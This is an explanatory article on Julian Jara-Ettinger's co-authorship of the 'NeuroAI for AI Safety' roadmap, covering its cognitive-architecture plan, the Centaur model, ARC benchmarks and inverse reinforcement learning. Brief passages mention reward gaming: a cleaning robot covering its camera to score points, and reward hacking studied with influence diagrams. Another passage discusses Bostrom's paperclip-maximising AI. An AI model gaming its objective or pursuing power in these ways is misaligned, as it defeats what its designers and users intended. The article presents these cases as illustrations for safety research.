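# Julian Jara-Ettinger and the "NeuroAI for AI Safety" roadmap

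## The roadmap and Jara-Ettinger's part in it

Julian Jara-Ettinger is a cognitive scientist at Yale University who studies how people work out what other people think and want. He co-authored *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) with Patrick Mineault, Niccolò Zanichelli and others. It is a technical roadmap of about a hundred pages on how the study of brains and minds could help make artificial intelligence safe. He shares credit for Section 5, "Develop better cognitive architectures", with Eli Bingham, Emily Mackevicius, Marcelo Mattar, Karen Schroeder and Zenna Tavares. A cognitive architecture is a formal theory, built from separate parts, of how a mind represents the world, updates its beliefs, reasons and acts.

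### Origin and premise

The Amaranth Foundation, a philanthropic funder of neuroscience and longevity research, produced the roadmap and first posted it on 27 November 2024. Mineault, the corresponding author, is a researcher there. He holds a doctorate in neuroscience from McGill University and worked at Google and then on brain-computer interfaces at Meta. Two weeks before the release, he gave an eight-minute talk, *NeuroAI for AI safety*, at the Ethereum developers' conference Devcon in Bangkok. In the talk's abstract, he tied the project to the idea of favouring technologies that help defenders more than attackers.

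Mineault and colleagues wrote for neuroscientists who might want to work on AI safety and for AI safety funders who might want to fund neuroscience. Amaranth funds neuroscience, so its conclusion that the field deserves more money is unsurprising. Mineault's team did seek outside criticism, and thanks eleven named reviewers of early drafts, including the neuroengineer Ed Boyden and the alignment researcher Jan Leike.

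Mineault and colleagues start from the premise that humans are the only known agents with general intelligence, and that humans cope well with unfamiliar situations, explore without too much damage and cooperate. If those traits come from the way the brain is built and learns, engineers might be able to carry some of them over into AI systems. Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that humans also wage war and favour their own kind, and that even a copy of an exemplary person would be a risky template. They propose to copy only selected properties. They single out the robustness of human perception and the human capacity for cooperation and theory of mind, and refer readers to Section 5 for the latter. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend, and to predict their actions from it.

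### Three parts of safety, eight proposals

To say what each proposal would be good for, the authors borrow a scheme that the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2018.

Specification means stating what a system should do, so that it does what people mean and not just what they literally asked for. A cleaning robot that earns points whenever its camera sees no dirt could earn them all by covering the camera, because the scoring is flawed. Robustness means safe behaviour in unexpected conditions. Mineault and colleagues give an example of its failure, in which a widely used recognition network confidently labels a photograph of a chihuahua as a microwave after a change to the image too slight for a person to notice. Assurance means checking that a system works as intended, which can involve examining its internal workings. In one image-recognition network, researchers found the units that detect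 curves, then wrote the connection weights for such a detector by hand and got the same main results.

Another label, simulation, is for proposals that would reproduce enough of a human mind to include all of its safety-relevant properties at once. The first version of the roadmap has seven proposals.

| Proposal | Part of safety | Section, version 1 | Section, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse-engineer the brain's sensory systems | Robustness | 2 | 2 |
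| Build "embodied digital twins": simulated brains and bodies trained on neural recordings and behaviour | Simulation | 3 | 3 |
| Build biophysically detailed models of the brain from its wiring and the activity of its cells | Simulation | 4 | 4 |
| Develop better cognitive architectures | Simulation, assurance | 5 | 5 |
| Fine-tune AI systems on brain data | Specification, robustness | 6 | 6 |
| Infer the brain's loss functions | Specification | 7 | 8 |
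| Use neuroscience methods to interpret AI systems | Assurance | 8 | 9 |

A loss function is a quantity that a learning system is trained to minimize. Inferring the brain's loss functions means working out what the brain is, in effect, optimizing.

The second version, of 3 April 2025, adds an eighth proposal as a new Section 7, written by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador alone. Zador's "evolutionary curriculum" would train AI agents in stages that follow evolutionary history, starting with movement and sensing and ending with language. It would pass what each generation learns to the next in compressed form, much as a genome does. The new section moves the one on loss functions from 7 to 8, so "Section 7" refers to a different section depending on the version. Section 5 kept its number and credit line.

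The proposals also differ in how closely they would copy the brain. Mineault and colleagues use three levels of description from the vision scientist David Marr: the problem a system solves, the algorithm it uses, and the physical machinery that runs the algorithm. Cognitive architectures and loss functions belong to the first level, and neuron-by-neuron simulation belongs to the last. They doubt that any one level is enough. Detailed simulation is probably many years off and wastes computation. Work that stays at the upper levels may miss whatever detail makes brains robust, a risk that applies directly to the plan Jara-Ettinger co-wrote.

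### How the authors judge a proposal

"NeuroAI for AI Safety" assesses each proposal in four steps. It first specifies the proposal, which often means making a loose idea from a blog post or white paper precise enough to assess. It then evaluates impact by considering which safety risk the proposal addresses, with a preference for work that helps safety without greatly increasing what AI systems can do. Next it evaluates feasibility, down to the tasks, species, brain areas and amounts of data the work would need. Finally, it recommends what to build or study.

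The feasibility step is the most useful part of the roadmap because it can count against a proposal. For example, fine-tuning on brain data has to compete with behavioural data, which are cheap. Brain recordings therefore have to offer either information that behaviour does not reveal or more information for the money. To assess the second possibility, "NeuroAI for AI Safety" takes 10 bits per second, an estimated ceiling for a wide range of overt behaviour, and compares it with the rates that experimenters have reported for different recording methods. Speech decoding from electrodes reached 13.33 bits per second, text decoding from functional MRI reached 6.95, and functional near-infrared spectroscopy, which shines light through the skull, reached 0.078. On these numbers, most non-invasive methods are far from providing more information for the money than behavioural data.

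"NeuroAI for AI Safety" extrapolates that a complete wiring diagram of a human brain would cost $20–59 trillion with electron microscopy, mostly because people have to correct the computer's tracing of each neuron. It then describes newer optical methods that could bring the cost below $1 billion if labels inside the cells can replace most of that manual correction.

Mineault and colleagues ordered the sections from the most concrete to the more conceptual, and Section 5 has fewer calculations than the earlier sections. Its evaluation describes the costs qualitatively, noting that the data, computing power and software engineering would all be expensive.

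### Jara-Ettinger's field

Jara-Ettinger grew up in Michoacán, Mexico, and studied physics and mathematics before turning to cognitive science, according to the biography published with Annie Brookman-Byrne's interview with him on the child-development site BOLD. He earned his doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2016 and is now an associate professor of psychology and computer science at Yale. Much of his work is with children. For a 2024–2026 research fellowship, he planned to test a large and culturally varied group of them online, as he explains in the Jacobs Foundation's profile *Julian Jara-Ettinger*. The tests would cover abilities that may underlie learning from others, such as judging how far to trust someone. He would then use computational models to relate those abilities to more complex social learning.

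In one example of his work, Jara-Ettinger and his co-authors studied what young children expect of a person who lacks knowledge. The study is in the NSF Public Access Repository, which collects publications from research funded by the US National Science Foundation. Adults expect people who don't know the answer to fall back on what has worked for them before, rather than simply get things wrong. In three experiments with 264 children aged four to six, the four-year-olds already had this expectation, but only the six-year-olds reliably used it to judge from people's behaviour what those people knew.

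Machine learning has a counterpart to this inference from behaviour to the mind behind it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes by how much an agent wants them, and the agent learns behaviour that scores well. Inverse reinforcement learning infers from behaviour the reward function that would explain it. If a woman walks past a nearby café to reach one further off, an observer could conclude that she likes the distant café better, but she may not know that the near one is open. The second explanation concerns her beliefs rather than her rewards, so theory of mind has to deal with more than preferences.

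Jara-Ettinger made the comparison in the title of a 2019 article, "Theory of mind as inverse reinforcement learning". Researchers trying to give machines a theory of mind still draw on it. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) cites it along with two of his papers on how people explain one another's actions by costs and rewards.

### What the credit line supports

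Jara-Ettinger shares responsibility for Section 5 as a whole. The six contributors left no account of who wrote which sentence, and the order of names on the title page doesn't help, because the first version lists its other eleven authors alphabetically after Mineault, Zanichelli and Joanne Peng.

Bingham, Mackevicius, Schroeder and Tavares all work at Basis, a nonprofit that wants to establish the mathematical principles of reasoning and build software on them, according to Basis' *Our Mission*. Bingham co-created Pyro, a language for probabilistic programs, which include random choices and which researchers can run forward to simulate behaviour or condition on data to explain it. Section 5 includes a plan for a new language of this kind and a plan for large experiments on human behaviour. Perhaps the Basis staff wrote the first plan and Jara-Ettinger wrote the second with Mattar of New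 York University, but this is only a guess based on their professions.

The guess is weak, because Jara-Ettinger works on both sides of that line. Marlene Berke's publications page lists, under the heading "In machines", a 2024 conference paper she wrote with Jara-Ettinger, Tavares and two others. It is about MetaCOG, a probabilistic model for learning "meta-cognitive visual representations". Metacognition is a mind's monitoring of its own workings. So Jara-Ettinger and Tavares had built a probabilistic model together before the roadmap came out, and either could have drafted the technical passages.

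Shared ideas are poor evidence of authorship too. Section 5 is based on resource rationality, the view that minds make the best use they can of limited time and computation. In a recent review article, Jara-Ettinger and his coauthors similarly argue that a full model of another person's mind would demand too much computation, so people learn to build simplified models that suit the situation. This close fit makes him a natural choice of contributor, but resource rationality has followers across cognitive science, neuroscience and AI, and any of the six could have brought it to the section.

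There is less evidence about Jara-Ettinger's part in the rest of the roadmap. As a co-author he put his name to the whole document and presumably thought it worth publishing, but that does not show whether he expects brain simulation to work or what he thinks of fine-tuning on brain data. Each section is meant to stand alone, and those on sensory systems, digital twins, biophysical models, brain data and loss functions open without a credit line. The section on loss functions matters most here because it contains the roadmap's main discussion of inverse reinforcement learning, the technique closest to Jara-Ettinger's own research. He may have advised on it, but there is no evidence that he did, so it is safest to attribute its arguments to Mineault and colleagues as a group.

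### Public statements on AI

As of December 2026, Jara-Ettinger is not known to have commented publicly on the roadmap, AI safety, or whether AI systems have minds. His recent papers are about people, including how they infer a social network from a few brief interactions and what they can tell about someone from the objects that person leaves behind.

The BOLD interview, which dates from Jara-Ettinger's fellowship, is about teaching and learning, but one remark bears on the roadmap's premise. He tells Brookman-Byrne that thinking about other minds is not a uniform capacity that every child acquires in the same way. Children probably tune it to the people around them, and current models do not yet explain the differences well. He was not talking about machines, but anyone who hopes to give an AI system a human-like theory of mind would have to decide which people's version to copy.

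In episode 155 of the Stanford Psychology Podcast, the hosts describe Jara-Ettinger's work as an attempt to build "a blueprint for more human-like social intelligence", a phrase that could cover machines. But the wording is theirs, and the paper they invited him to discuss, "Tracking minds in communication", is about how people keep track of one another's thoughts in conversation.

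## The plan for cognitive architectures that Jara-Ettinger co-wrote

Section 5 begins by criticizing how companies develop AI. Developers test many models, keep those with the best benchmark scores, and repeat. This has produced very capable systems, but nobody has a theory that predicts what the next system will be able to do or how it will fail. Jara-Ettinger and five other contributors propose to build such a theory from what cognitive scientists know about people.

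### From a definition of safety to human data

Building a safe system, or checking that one is safe, requires a definition of "safe" precise enough for a computer to run. The contributors think human inductive biases would supply much of that definition. An inductive bias is a built-in preference for some interpretations of limited data over others. A child who assumes that objects still exist when out of sight, and that solid things don't pass through each other, needs fewer dangerous experiments to learn about a kitchen. Social biases similarly let a child learn a rule of conduct from very few examples. If researchers had a formal description of an AI system's biases, they could predict some of its mistakes.

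Nobody knows how to write these biases out at scale. Researchers have hand-coded a few of them into small systems that match people on particular tasks, but have not got much further. The contributors therefore propose that researchers specify the biases implicitly, by choosing tasks in which the biases matter, recording what people do, and training a model to fit the records. A model that behaves as people do across enough of these tasks should have learned something that plays the same role as the biases.

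The argument starts with the need for an explicit statement but ends with a dataset, and a model could fit that dataset while researchers still didn't know what it had learned. To address this, the contributors propose a later stage that turns behaviour into readable programs, so the safety case depends heavily on that stage. Human data also contain prejudice and overconfidence along with caution, and someone would still have to decide which to keep.

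The plan is built around resource rationality. Researchers who use this approach ask what problem a mind is solving, what the ideal solution would be, and then what the best solution is for a mind with limited time and computation. For example, a chess player with five minutes left should stop searching when further thought is unlikely to be worth the time. On this view, many human shortcuts are sensible ways to save time and effort, and a theory of them can predict when people will think harder. The same analysis applies to AI systems, which also have limited computation. The contributors want to turn resource rationality into a model of the whole mind.

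### Tasks and behavioural data

For specification, the plan calls for a large suite of benchmark tasks. The contributors want tasks on which people do much better than AI, because such a gap suggests that people have a useful bias that machines lack. The tasks should also require broad generalisation, and people and machines should be able to do them through the same interface. Their main example is ARC, a set of puzzles by the AI researcher François Chollet. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. A computer receives the grids as integers, and a person sees the same integers as colours.

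Other data could come from psychology experiments, video games, animal studies and records of people working on sites such as GitHub. The contributors suggest animal studies partly because animals show abilities such as spatial reasoning without the influence of language or culture.

The contributors consider existing datasets inadequate. Most record either behaviour or brain activity during a single constrained task with fixed rules, whereas people are most impressive when circumstances change and they have to get something right the first time. The contributors therefore want experiments that change the task in controlled ways and follow the same people across many tasks. One suggested setup puts participants in virtual reality on a treadmill that lets them walk in any direction, while instruments record their gaze, pupil size and posture.

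### A programming language for minds and tasks

The contributors propose a new probabilistic programming language for assurance. For example, a program in such a language could model the choices people made in an experiment that Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) reanalysed in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. Participants chose between two products, each rated good or bad by four experts, some more reliable than others. The program could pick a strategy at random, such as counting the good ratings or trusting the most reliable expert, apply it to the ratings, and add some noise to the choice. Running the program simulates shoppers' choices, and inference software can use real choices to work out which strategies probably produced them.

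Probabilistic programming languages already exist, including Stan, PyMC and Bingham's Pyro. The contributors want one where a program can call a large AI model as a single step, for instance to judge how a person would read a product description. They also want a standard library of modules for capacities such as perception, working memory and attention.

The language would describe tasks as well as minds. A model of a mind relates an agent's beliefs to its observations, while a task relates the agent's sensors and actions to the outside world. Researchers now have to force a new task into an old template, which loses some of its structure, or write everything from scratch. The language would let them assemble tasks from reusable parts, many borrowed from causal inference. One part is the influence diagram, a chart of an agent's decisions, the chance events around them and the payoffs. Safety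 researchers already use these diagrams to analyse reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. Another part is an operation for reasoning about reasoning, which a program needs to model one mind thinking about another.

The contributors expect separate modules to make a system easier to check. Suppose a delivery robot drives into a glass door. If perception and planning are separate modules, engineers can look at what perception passed to planning and see whether perception missed the door or planning failed to avoid it. A single large neural network has no such obvious place to look. Separate modules also let engineers add a safeguard between them, such as a rule that the robot stops when perception's confidence is low.

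This advantage is real but limited. Modules that pass their own tests can still fail when combined. Calls to a large AI model are also opaque, so the more a program relies on them, the less of its work anyone can inspect.

### Three linked foundation models

For robustness, the contributors propose three foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks. Together, the three models would take a task as input and return a full account of how an intelligent agent represents it, reasons about it and acts.

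| Model | Input | Output | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | A task and its context | Predicted or simulated behaviour | Large datasets of human, animal and AI behaviour |
| Cognitive | A task, behavioural data, or both | Source code of a probabilistic program | Data simulated by the behavioural model, existing programs, people's written reasoning, eye and mouse movements |
| Inference | A program's prior assumptions, data and a limit on resources | The conclusions that a mind with those resources would reach | Published models and their results, synthetic data from the cognitive model, slow but accurate calculations, people's stated beliefs and response times |

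In the product task, suppose that only the most reliable expert likes product A, while the second and third most reliable both like product B. Given a description of the task, the behavioural model would predict that, say, 41% of shoppers choose A, without an explanation.

The cognitive model would take the task and many such choices, and write a program that could have produced those choices. The program might score each product by two rules and average the scores. One rule counts good ratings, which gives A 1 point and B 2. The other trusts the best experts most, with weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, which gives A 1 point and B 0.75. The averages are 1 for A and 1.375 for B. If the chance of each choice is proportional to the exponential of its score, shoppers pick A about 41% of the time. The counting rule alone would predict 27%. A researcher can read this program, dispute it and test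 it on new products.

The inference model would take the program, the ratings and a time limit, and return what a shopper with that much time would conclude. The arithmetic is trivial in this example, but it becomes hard if shoppers must also learn from past purchases how reliable each expert is, because a great many combinations of reliabilities would fit their experience. Exact calculation is impractical for most such problems, so specialists now design approximations by hand. The inference model would learn to produce approximations directly, with rougher answers when time is short.

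With a good behavioural model, researchers would not need a new human experiment for every hypothesis. Musslick (2025) compares the potential value of a reliable simulator of participants to that of AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. The cognitive model would replace much of the theory-writing that researchers now do by hand.

### What the contributors say it would cost

The contributors believe current technology is enough to build all this, though the data, computing power and engineering would be expensive. The programming language alone would take about as much engineering as PyTorch, the software used for much of deep learning.

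They also describe the technical risks as mostly independent, which seems too optimistic. The cognitive model would learn partly from data that the behavioural model simulates, and the inference model partly from data that the cognitive model generates, so an early error could spread to the later models. The contributors hope for AI systems that are more capable as well as safer, which conflicts somewhat with the roadmap's preference for safety work that does little to raise capabilities.

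### The ARC puzzles since 2024

"NeuroAI for AI Safety" cited ARC as a test that language models had not yet solved at human level, even with enormous computing budgets. But by March 2026, both the original puzzles and a harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, were "effectively saturated", according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. In the 2026 competition, Yi-Chia Chen's system scored 91.25% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*. The winning score a year earlier was 24.03%.

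ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games that have no stated rules or goal. ARC Prize (2026), the foundation behind the benchmarks, launched it in March and reported scores of 100% for humans and 0.26% for the best AI. The human score means that at least two people beat each game. Many individuals failed, and on one game only 6 of 12 participants succeeded, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*.

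The gap lasted about six months. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September the model scored 62.7% in the standard setup, which the foundation uses to compare companies, and 99.9% in a setup that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves. With its reasoning preserved, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels. By December, its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 100% with its reasoning preserved, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the standard setup with 81.2%.

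This undermines the contributors' way of choosing tasks. If a team spent two years collecting human data on ARC-like puzzles, models could close the gap with humans before the team finished. Faisal attributes the 2026 gains to symbolic reasoning and adaptation during the test. If that is right, a model can reach human-level scores on these puzzles without first learning to imitate people.

The way the gap closed does support another part of the plan. The contributors had argued that people cope with unfamiliar situations by composing program-like representations, and the same strategy works well for AI. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write the rules of each game as an executable program, test the program against what happened, and use it to plan. This method raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games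 from 13.33% to 95.35%, with no change to its weights. Astra also invented a compact notation for objects and rules, apparently for a similar purpose.

It is weaker evidence about safety, because these programs describe games and the plan needs programs that describe minds. A system that finishes a game in fewer moves than a person also may not be as cautious as that person.

### Centaur and the dispute over it

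The contributors also cited a language model fine-tuned on data from 160 psychology tasks. The description fits Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues had presented a month before the roadmap in the preprint *Centaur* (2024). Mattar, one of the six contributors, co-authored both and so helped to build what is in effect an early behavioural foundation model.

Binz and colleagues transcribed 160 experiments into plain text, with 60,092 participants and 10,681,650 choices, and called the collection Psych-101. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, to predict the choices. They left the original weights alone and added a small correction to each layer:

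Y = XW + αXL₁L₂

Here X is the layer's input, Y is its output, W is the fixed weights, and α sets the size of the correction. Training changes only the narrow matrices L₁ and L₂, which add 0.15% to the number of parameters. Training took about five days on one GPU.

To test Centaur, the team held back a tenth of the participants in each experiment. They scored each model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to a person's actual choice, so lower is better. Centaur averaged 0.44, Llama without the extra training 0.58, and specialised cognitive models 0.56. This means Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64% to the choice the person made, and the specialised models about 57%. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also scored 0.42 on a gambling task with three options, after training on versions with two options or more than three, while a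 specialised model carried over from a two-option task scored 0.98.

These results suggest that the behavioural part of the plan is feasible and would require fewer resources than the contributors suggested. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) reports that a model with 0.6 billion parameters can match a reproduction of Centaur on new participants. The limited coverage of the training data is a bigger problem. Psych-101 consists mostly of learning and decision-making tasks and draws heavily on Western and educated participants. It so far includes little social psychology, although social biases are among the biases the contributors most want to capture.

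Critics dispute the conclusions Binz and colleagues drew from the results. The critique *Centaur: A model without a theory* accepts that Psych-101 is valuable but argues that Centaur has not faced severe tests and that successful prediction is not explanation. It also argues that Centaur lacks the basic limits of a human mind and so behaves implausibly under simple changes to an experiment. Jeffery Bowers and colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur predicted human response times well, but they derived those predictions indirectly, from how uncertain Centaur was about each choice. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also questions whether matching human behaviour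 shows that a model matches human mechanisms.

The objection about explanation does little to weaken Section 5, because the section's contributors make the same point. They write that a model of behaviour cannot explain the constraints that shape intelligence, and they propose the cognitive model for that reason. There is no known point-by-point reply from Binz and colleagues, but they too had called Centaur a step towards a theory and had tried to show how it could lead to one.

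For their demonstration on the product task, they asked DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to explain the participants' choices. One of its suggestions was that people choose the product with more good ratings and let the most reliable expert break ties. As a formal model, this rule fitted better than the three strategies in the original study but worse than Centaur, scoring 181.7 against Centaur's 72.5 on a measure where lower is better. The team then looked at choices that Centaur predicted and the rule missed. In all of them, people had picked the product with fewer good ratings but the backing of a more reliable expert, like product A above. When the team replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of counting good ratings and trusting the best expert, the score fell to 71.7. The new model was as accurate as Centaur and simple enough to read. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation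 Models of Human Cognition* (2026) cites this kind of refinement as a route to better explanatory models.

This is close to what the cognitive foundation model would do, but people picked the promising explanation, turned it into equations and spotted the pattern in its errors. The study also had fewer than 100 participants and used a very simple task.

The objection about human limits is more serious for the plan than for the product study, where the team checked every revision against real choices, so a flaw in Centaur could not have done much harm. The contributors want to use simulated behaviour in place of new experiments. If the simulator's memory far exceeds a person's, the cognitive model could produce readable programs for behaviour that no human would show.

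## Theory of mind and the inference of values

Mineault and colleagues refer readers to Section 5 for theory of mind, but the term does not appear in that section's text. The closest material there is a proposal for programs in which one mind reasons about another.

### Minds inside minds

In a probabilistic programming language such as Stan, a researcher conditions a finished program from outside, for instance to infer from a person's action what she probably wanted and believed. The contributors want conditioning to be an ordinary operation that can be used anywhere in the code, even inside another conditioning operation. A model of an observer could then contain a model of the person being observed, which could in turn contain a model of the observer.

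Jara-Ettinger tells Brookman-Byrne that children learn more from an example when they think about why the teacher chose it. Suppose a teacher explains the word "bird" with a robin, a penguin and an ostrich. A child can work out that a bird doesn't have to fly, because a teacher who wanted to say that birds fly would have left out the penguin and the ostrich. The teacher chose the examples by predicting what the child would conclude. A program that models the child therefore needs a model of the teacher, which must include a simpler model of the child.

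Each layer of reasoning about other minds multiplies the number of combinations to consider. If every mind has ten possibilities to weigh, three layers involve 1,000 combinations and five involve 100,000. People presumably don't work through them all, which is one reason to take seriously Jara-Ettinger's view that they use simplified models of each other.

On nested operations, the contributors cite a 2014 paper by Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman on modelling theory of mind with probabilistic programs, and a 2019 paper that Tavares co-wrote. They say such operations would let a researcher define inverse reinforcement learning in terms of the forward problem, by writing a program that chooses actions to earn rewards and then conditioning it on observed actions. Section 5 cites none of Jara-Ettinger's papers, so he may not have drafted the passage closest to his subject.

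### Data and training stages

Two other sections mention theory of mind by name. In Section 6, on fine-tuning AI with brain data, Mineault and colleagues recommend recording brain activity while people make moral and social decisions, cooperate and think about other minds. They suggest having people play games, and recording each person for at least ten hours to overcome noise. One candidate is Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Players see everyone's cards but their own, and a hint is useful mainly to a player who considers why a teammate gave it.

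There is little evidence yet that such recordings would help. Mineault and colleagues report that researchers who tried fine-tuning language models on brain scans of people making moral decisions found no effect, possibly because they had too little data. They know of no clear demonstration that brain data improves a model in a way directly relevant to safety.

In Section 7, Zador places theory of mind late in the evolutionary curriculum, borrowing a sequence of five breakthroughs from the writer Max Bennett: steering, learning by trial and error, internal simulation, modelling other minds, and speech. AI agents would face tasks that require theory of mind only after they could simulate the physical consequences of their actions.

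Both proposals would need a way to tell whether a system has acquired theory of mind, and a single test is unlikely to be enough. Jara-Ettinger told Brookman-Byrne that two-year-olds outperform adult chimpanzees and orangutans on social tasks, but that children misinterpret remarks in ways no adult would. Some tasks may simply be harder. He also suggested that children may be especially skilled when learning from someone. If so, a system could do well on one kind of social task and badly on another.

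### What a walk past a café reveals

Jara-Ettinger's own papers are about how people infer goals. His 2019 article "Theory of mind as inverse reinforcement learning" treats an observer's expectations about other people as a reinforcement learning model. To predict what someone will do, the observer runs the model with a guess at that person's beliefs and desires. To explain what someone did, the observer works backwards from the action to the beliefs and desires behind it. Jara-Ettinger and his co-authors also argue that people assume others weigh rewards against costs and tend to choose the option with the best balance. They call this assumption the naive utility calculus.

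Suppose a woman walks past a near café to reach a far one. Reaching the near café takes 1 unit of effort, and reaching the far one takes 3. An observer starts with two equally likely explanations: she values the cafés equally, or she values the far one 4 units more. Utility is reward minus cost, which here is effort, so the far café's utility is 2 units lower than the near one's under the first explanation and 2 units higher under the second.

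People don't always choose the better option, so the observer also needs a rule for how reliably they do. A common one is the logistic rule:

P(far) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (U_far − U_near)))

U is the utility of each café, and β is how sensitive she is to the difference between them. When β is 0, she chooses at random, and as it grows she picks the better café more reliably. An observer can then use Bayes' rule to compare how likely the walk was under each explanation.

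| What the observer assumes | Chance she walks to the far café if she likes both equally | Chance if she prefers the far one | Probability that she prefers it, given the walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| She knows both cafés, β = 1 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| She knows both cafés, β = 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| She doesn't know the near café | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Even odds that she knows it, β = 1 | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.63 |

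The walk is the same in every row. If she doesn't know about the near café, she would walk to the far one whatever her tastes, so the observer learns nothing about her tastes. In the last row, the observer is also two-thirds sure that she doesn't know about the near café. This is why Jara-Ettinger's work covers knowledge as well as preference, including his study of what young children expect of people who lack knowledge.

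Watching for longer doesn't necessarily help the observer. Suppose the woman walks to the far café five mornings in a row, and that if she didn't know about the near one at the start, she never finds out. In the last row's case, the probability that she prefers the far café falls slightly, from 0.63 to 0.60, and after twenty mornings it is 0.52. A woman who knew both cafés would probably have stopped at the near one occasionally, so each morning she goes to the far one makes it more likely that she doesn't know the near one exists. The observer would learn far more by telling her about it and watching what she does next.

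Researchers call this a problem of identifiability because the available data can't single out one explanation among the many that fit. Another difficulty is that doubling every reward and cost in the formula while halving β leaves all the predictions unchanged, so her choices alone can't distinguish strong preferences acted on carelessly from weak ones acted on carefully. Inverse reinforcement learning always needs some assumption about how rational people are.

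In practice, such models are limited because someone has to write down the possible explanations in advance. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, the 2025 paper that draws on Jara-Ettinger's article, instead uses a language model to propose what a person might believe or want and to estimate how likely each possibility makes the observed actions. A Bayesian calculation then weighs the possibilities. The combination came close to the ideal answers on a test task and did better than language models alone. It is a small working example of what the contributors to Section 5 want, a probabilistic program that calls a large model as one of its steps. It also shares that design's weakness, because the calculation can't consider a possibility the language model never suggests, such as that the woman might not know about the near café.

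### The search for the brain's own rewards

In Section 8, Mineault and colleagues discuss finding the rules in the brain that make people want things, so that engineers can build some of those rules into an AI system as its own motives. This is a different kind of inference from theory of mind, which would let an assistant work out that its user wants coffee, and it might then fetch some. An assistant could be good at inferring what its user wants without having any human motives, and one with human-like motives could still misread its user.

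Mineault and colleagues would copy motives selectively, screening out aggression, power-seeking and sycophancy. They also suggest giving AI systems values that complement human ones, since parties competing for the same niche tend to conflict. They illustrate the benefit with Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that turns everything, including people, into paperclips. An agent with prosocial rewards would avoid causing mass suffering. One with a drive to explore safely would avoid large, irreversible changes even if it had misunderstood its task. One with homeostatic drives, which weaken as they are satisfied, would value each additional paperclip less.

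Human drives don't all weaken in this way, which makes the homeostatic case less reassuring. Mineault and colleagues note that water stops being rewarding once thirst is gone, but that the reward from food never saturates completely, perhaps because the body can store fat. Some researchers partly blame this for the obesity epidemic. Engineers would have to choose which drives to copy, which would require knowing them in detail.

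The plan is to gain that knowledge by comparing brains with artificial networks, studying the reward system, and cataloguing drives that evolved long ago.

### Flat Brain-Scores

Researchers compare brains with artificial networks by training networks on different loss functions and checking which network's internal activity best predicts recordings from a brain. If networks trained to name objects matched the visual system better than networks trained to predict the next video frame, that would be some evidence about what the visual system optimizes.

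Brain-Score is a public leaderboard for such comparisons. Mineault and colleagues found that its scores for visual models on nine sets of brain recordings had stayed flat for about six years. The leaderboard doesn't list submission dates, so they estimated the timing from the order of submission. Over the same period, models quickly mastered many other benchmarks. At some point, image classifiers had also begun to resemble the brain less as they got better at classifying.

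They offer three possible reasons. Most of the networks may be too similar, since engineers built them for much the same purposes. The scores are also noisy, and apparently harmless changes to the scoring method can change the models' ranking. Finally, the scores may not distinguish between loss functions at all. The best example comes from Richard Antonello and Alexander Huth, who compared language networks trained to predict the next word with networks trained to translate German into English. Both predicted the brain responses of people listening to English podcasts equally well. The listeners spoke only English, so their brains were surely not trained to translate German. Instead, both kinds of training had produced features that are useful for understanding language.

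As in the café example, more of the same data won't solve this problem. Mineault and colleagues recommend choosing stimuli for which rival models make different predictions, testing a much wider range of loss functions, and intervening directly in the brain. Researchers have done some of this in flies, for which they have a complete wiring diagram. Without such changes, a good Brain-Score is weak evidence that a network shares the brain's goals.

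### Dopamine and behaviour

The reward system looks more promising because theory and biology already fit together there. Certain dopamine neurons fire more when a reward is better than expected and less when an expected reward fails to arrive. In reinforcement learning, this signal is the reward prediction error, δ:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward, V is the total future reward the animal expects from a situation, and γ, between 0 and 1, discounts what comes later. Mineault and colleagues suggest that researchers could measure δ in the brain and solve for r:

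r = δ + V(now) − γV(next)

Suppose an animal expected 2 units of reward, its dopamine neurons signal an error of 1, and it expects no further reward. The reward it received was worth 3. But researchers can't observe the expectation directly, and if it was 4, the same error would mean the reward was worth 5. Dopamine neurons also carry several kinds of signal, which vary with the animal's internal state and change over time.

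Real rewards are also more complex than the r in the equation. They come from many drives, including hunger, sleep, parental care and social recognition, and they change with need, age and social setting. A reward function that fits someone who is hungry may not fit them after a meal. People also respond to learned rewards such as money, which the brain must somehow build from inborn ones. The best-understood case of learned reward is birdsong. A young songbird memorizes its tutor's song and compares its own attempts with the memory, and its dopamine neurons fire when a note comes out better than expected. Mineault and colleagues think people may acquire aesthetic and cultural values in a similar way, though nobody has traced the human circuits.

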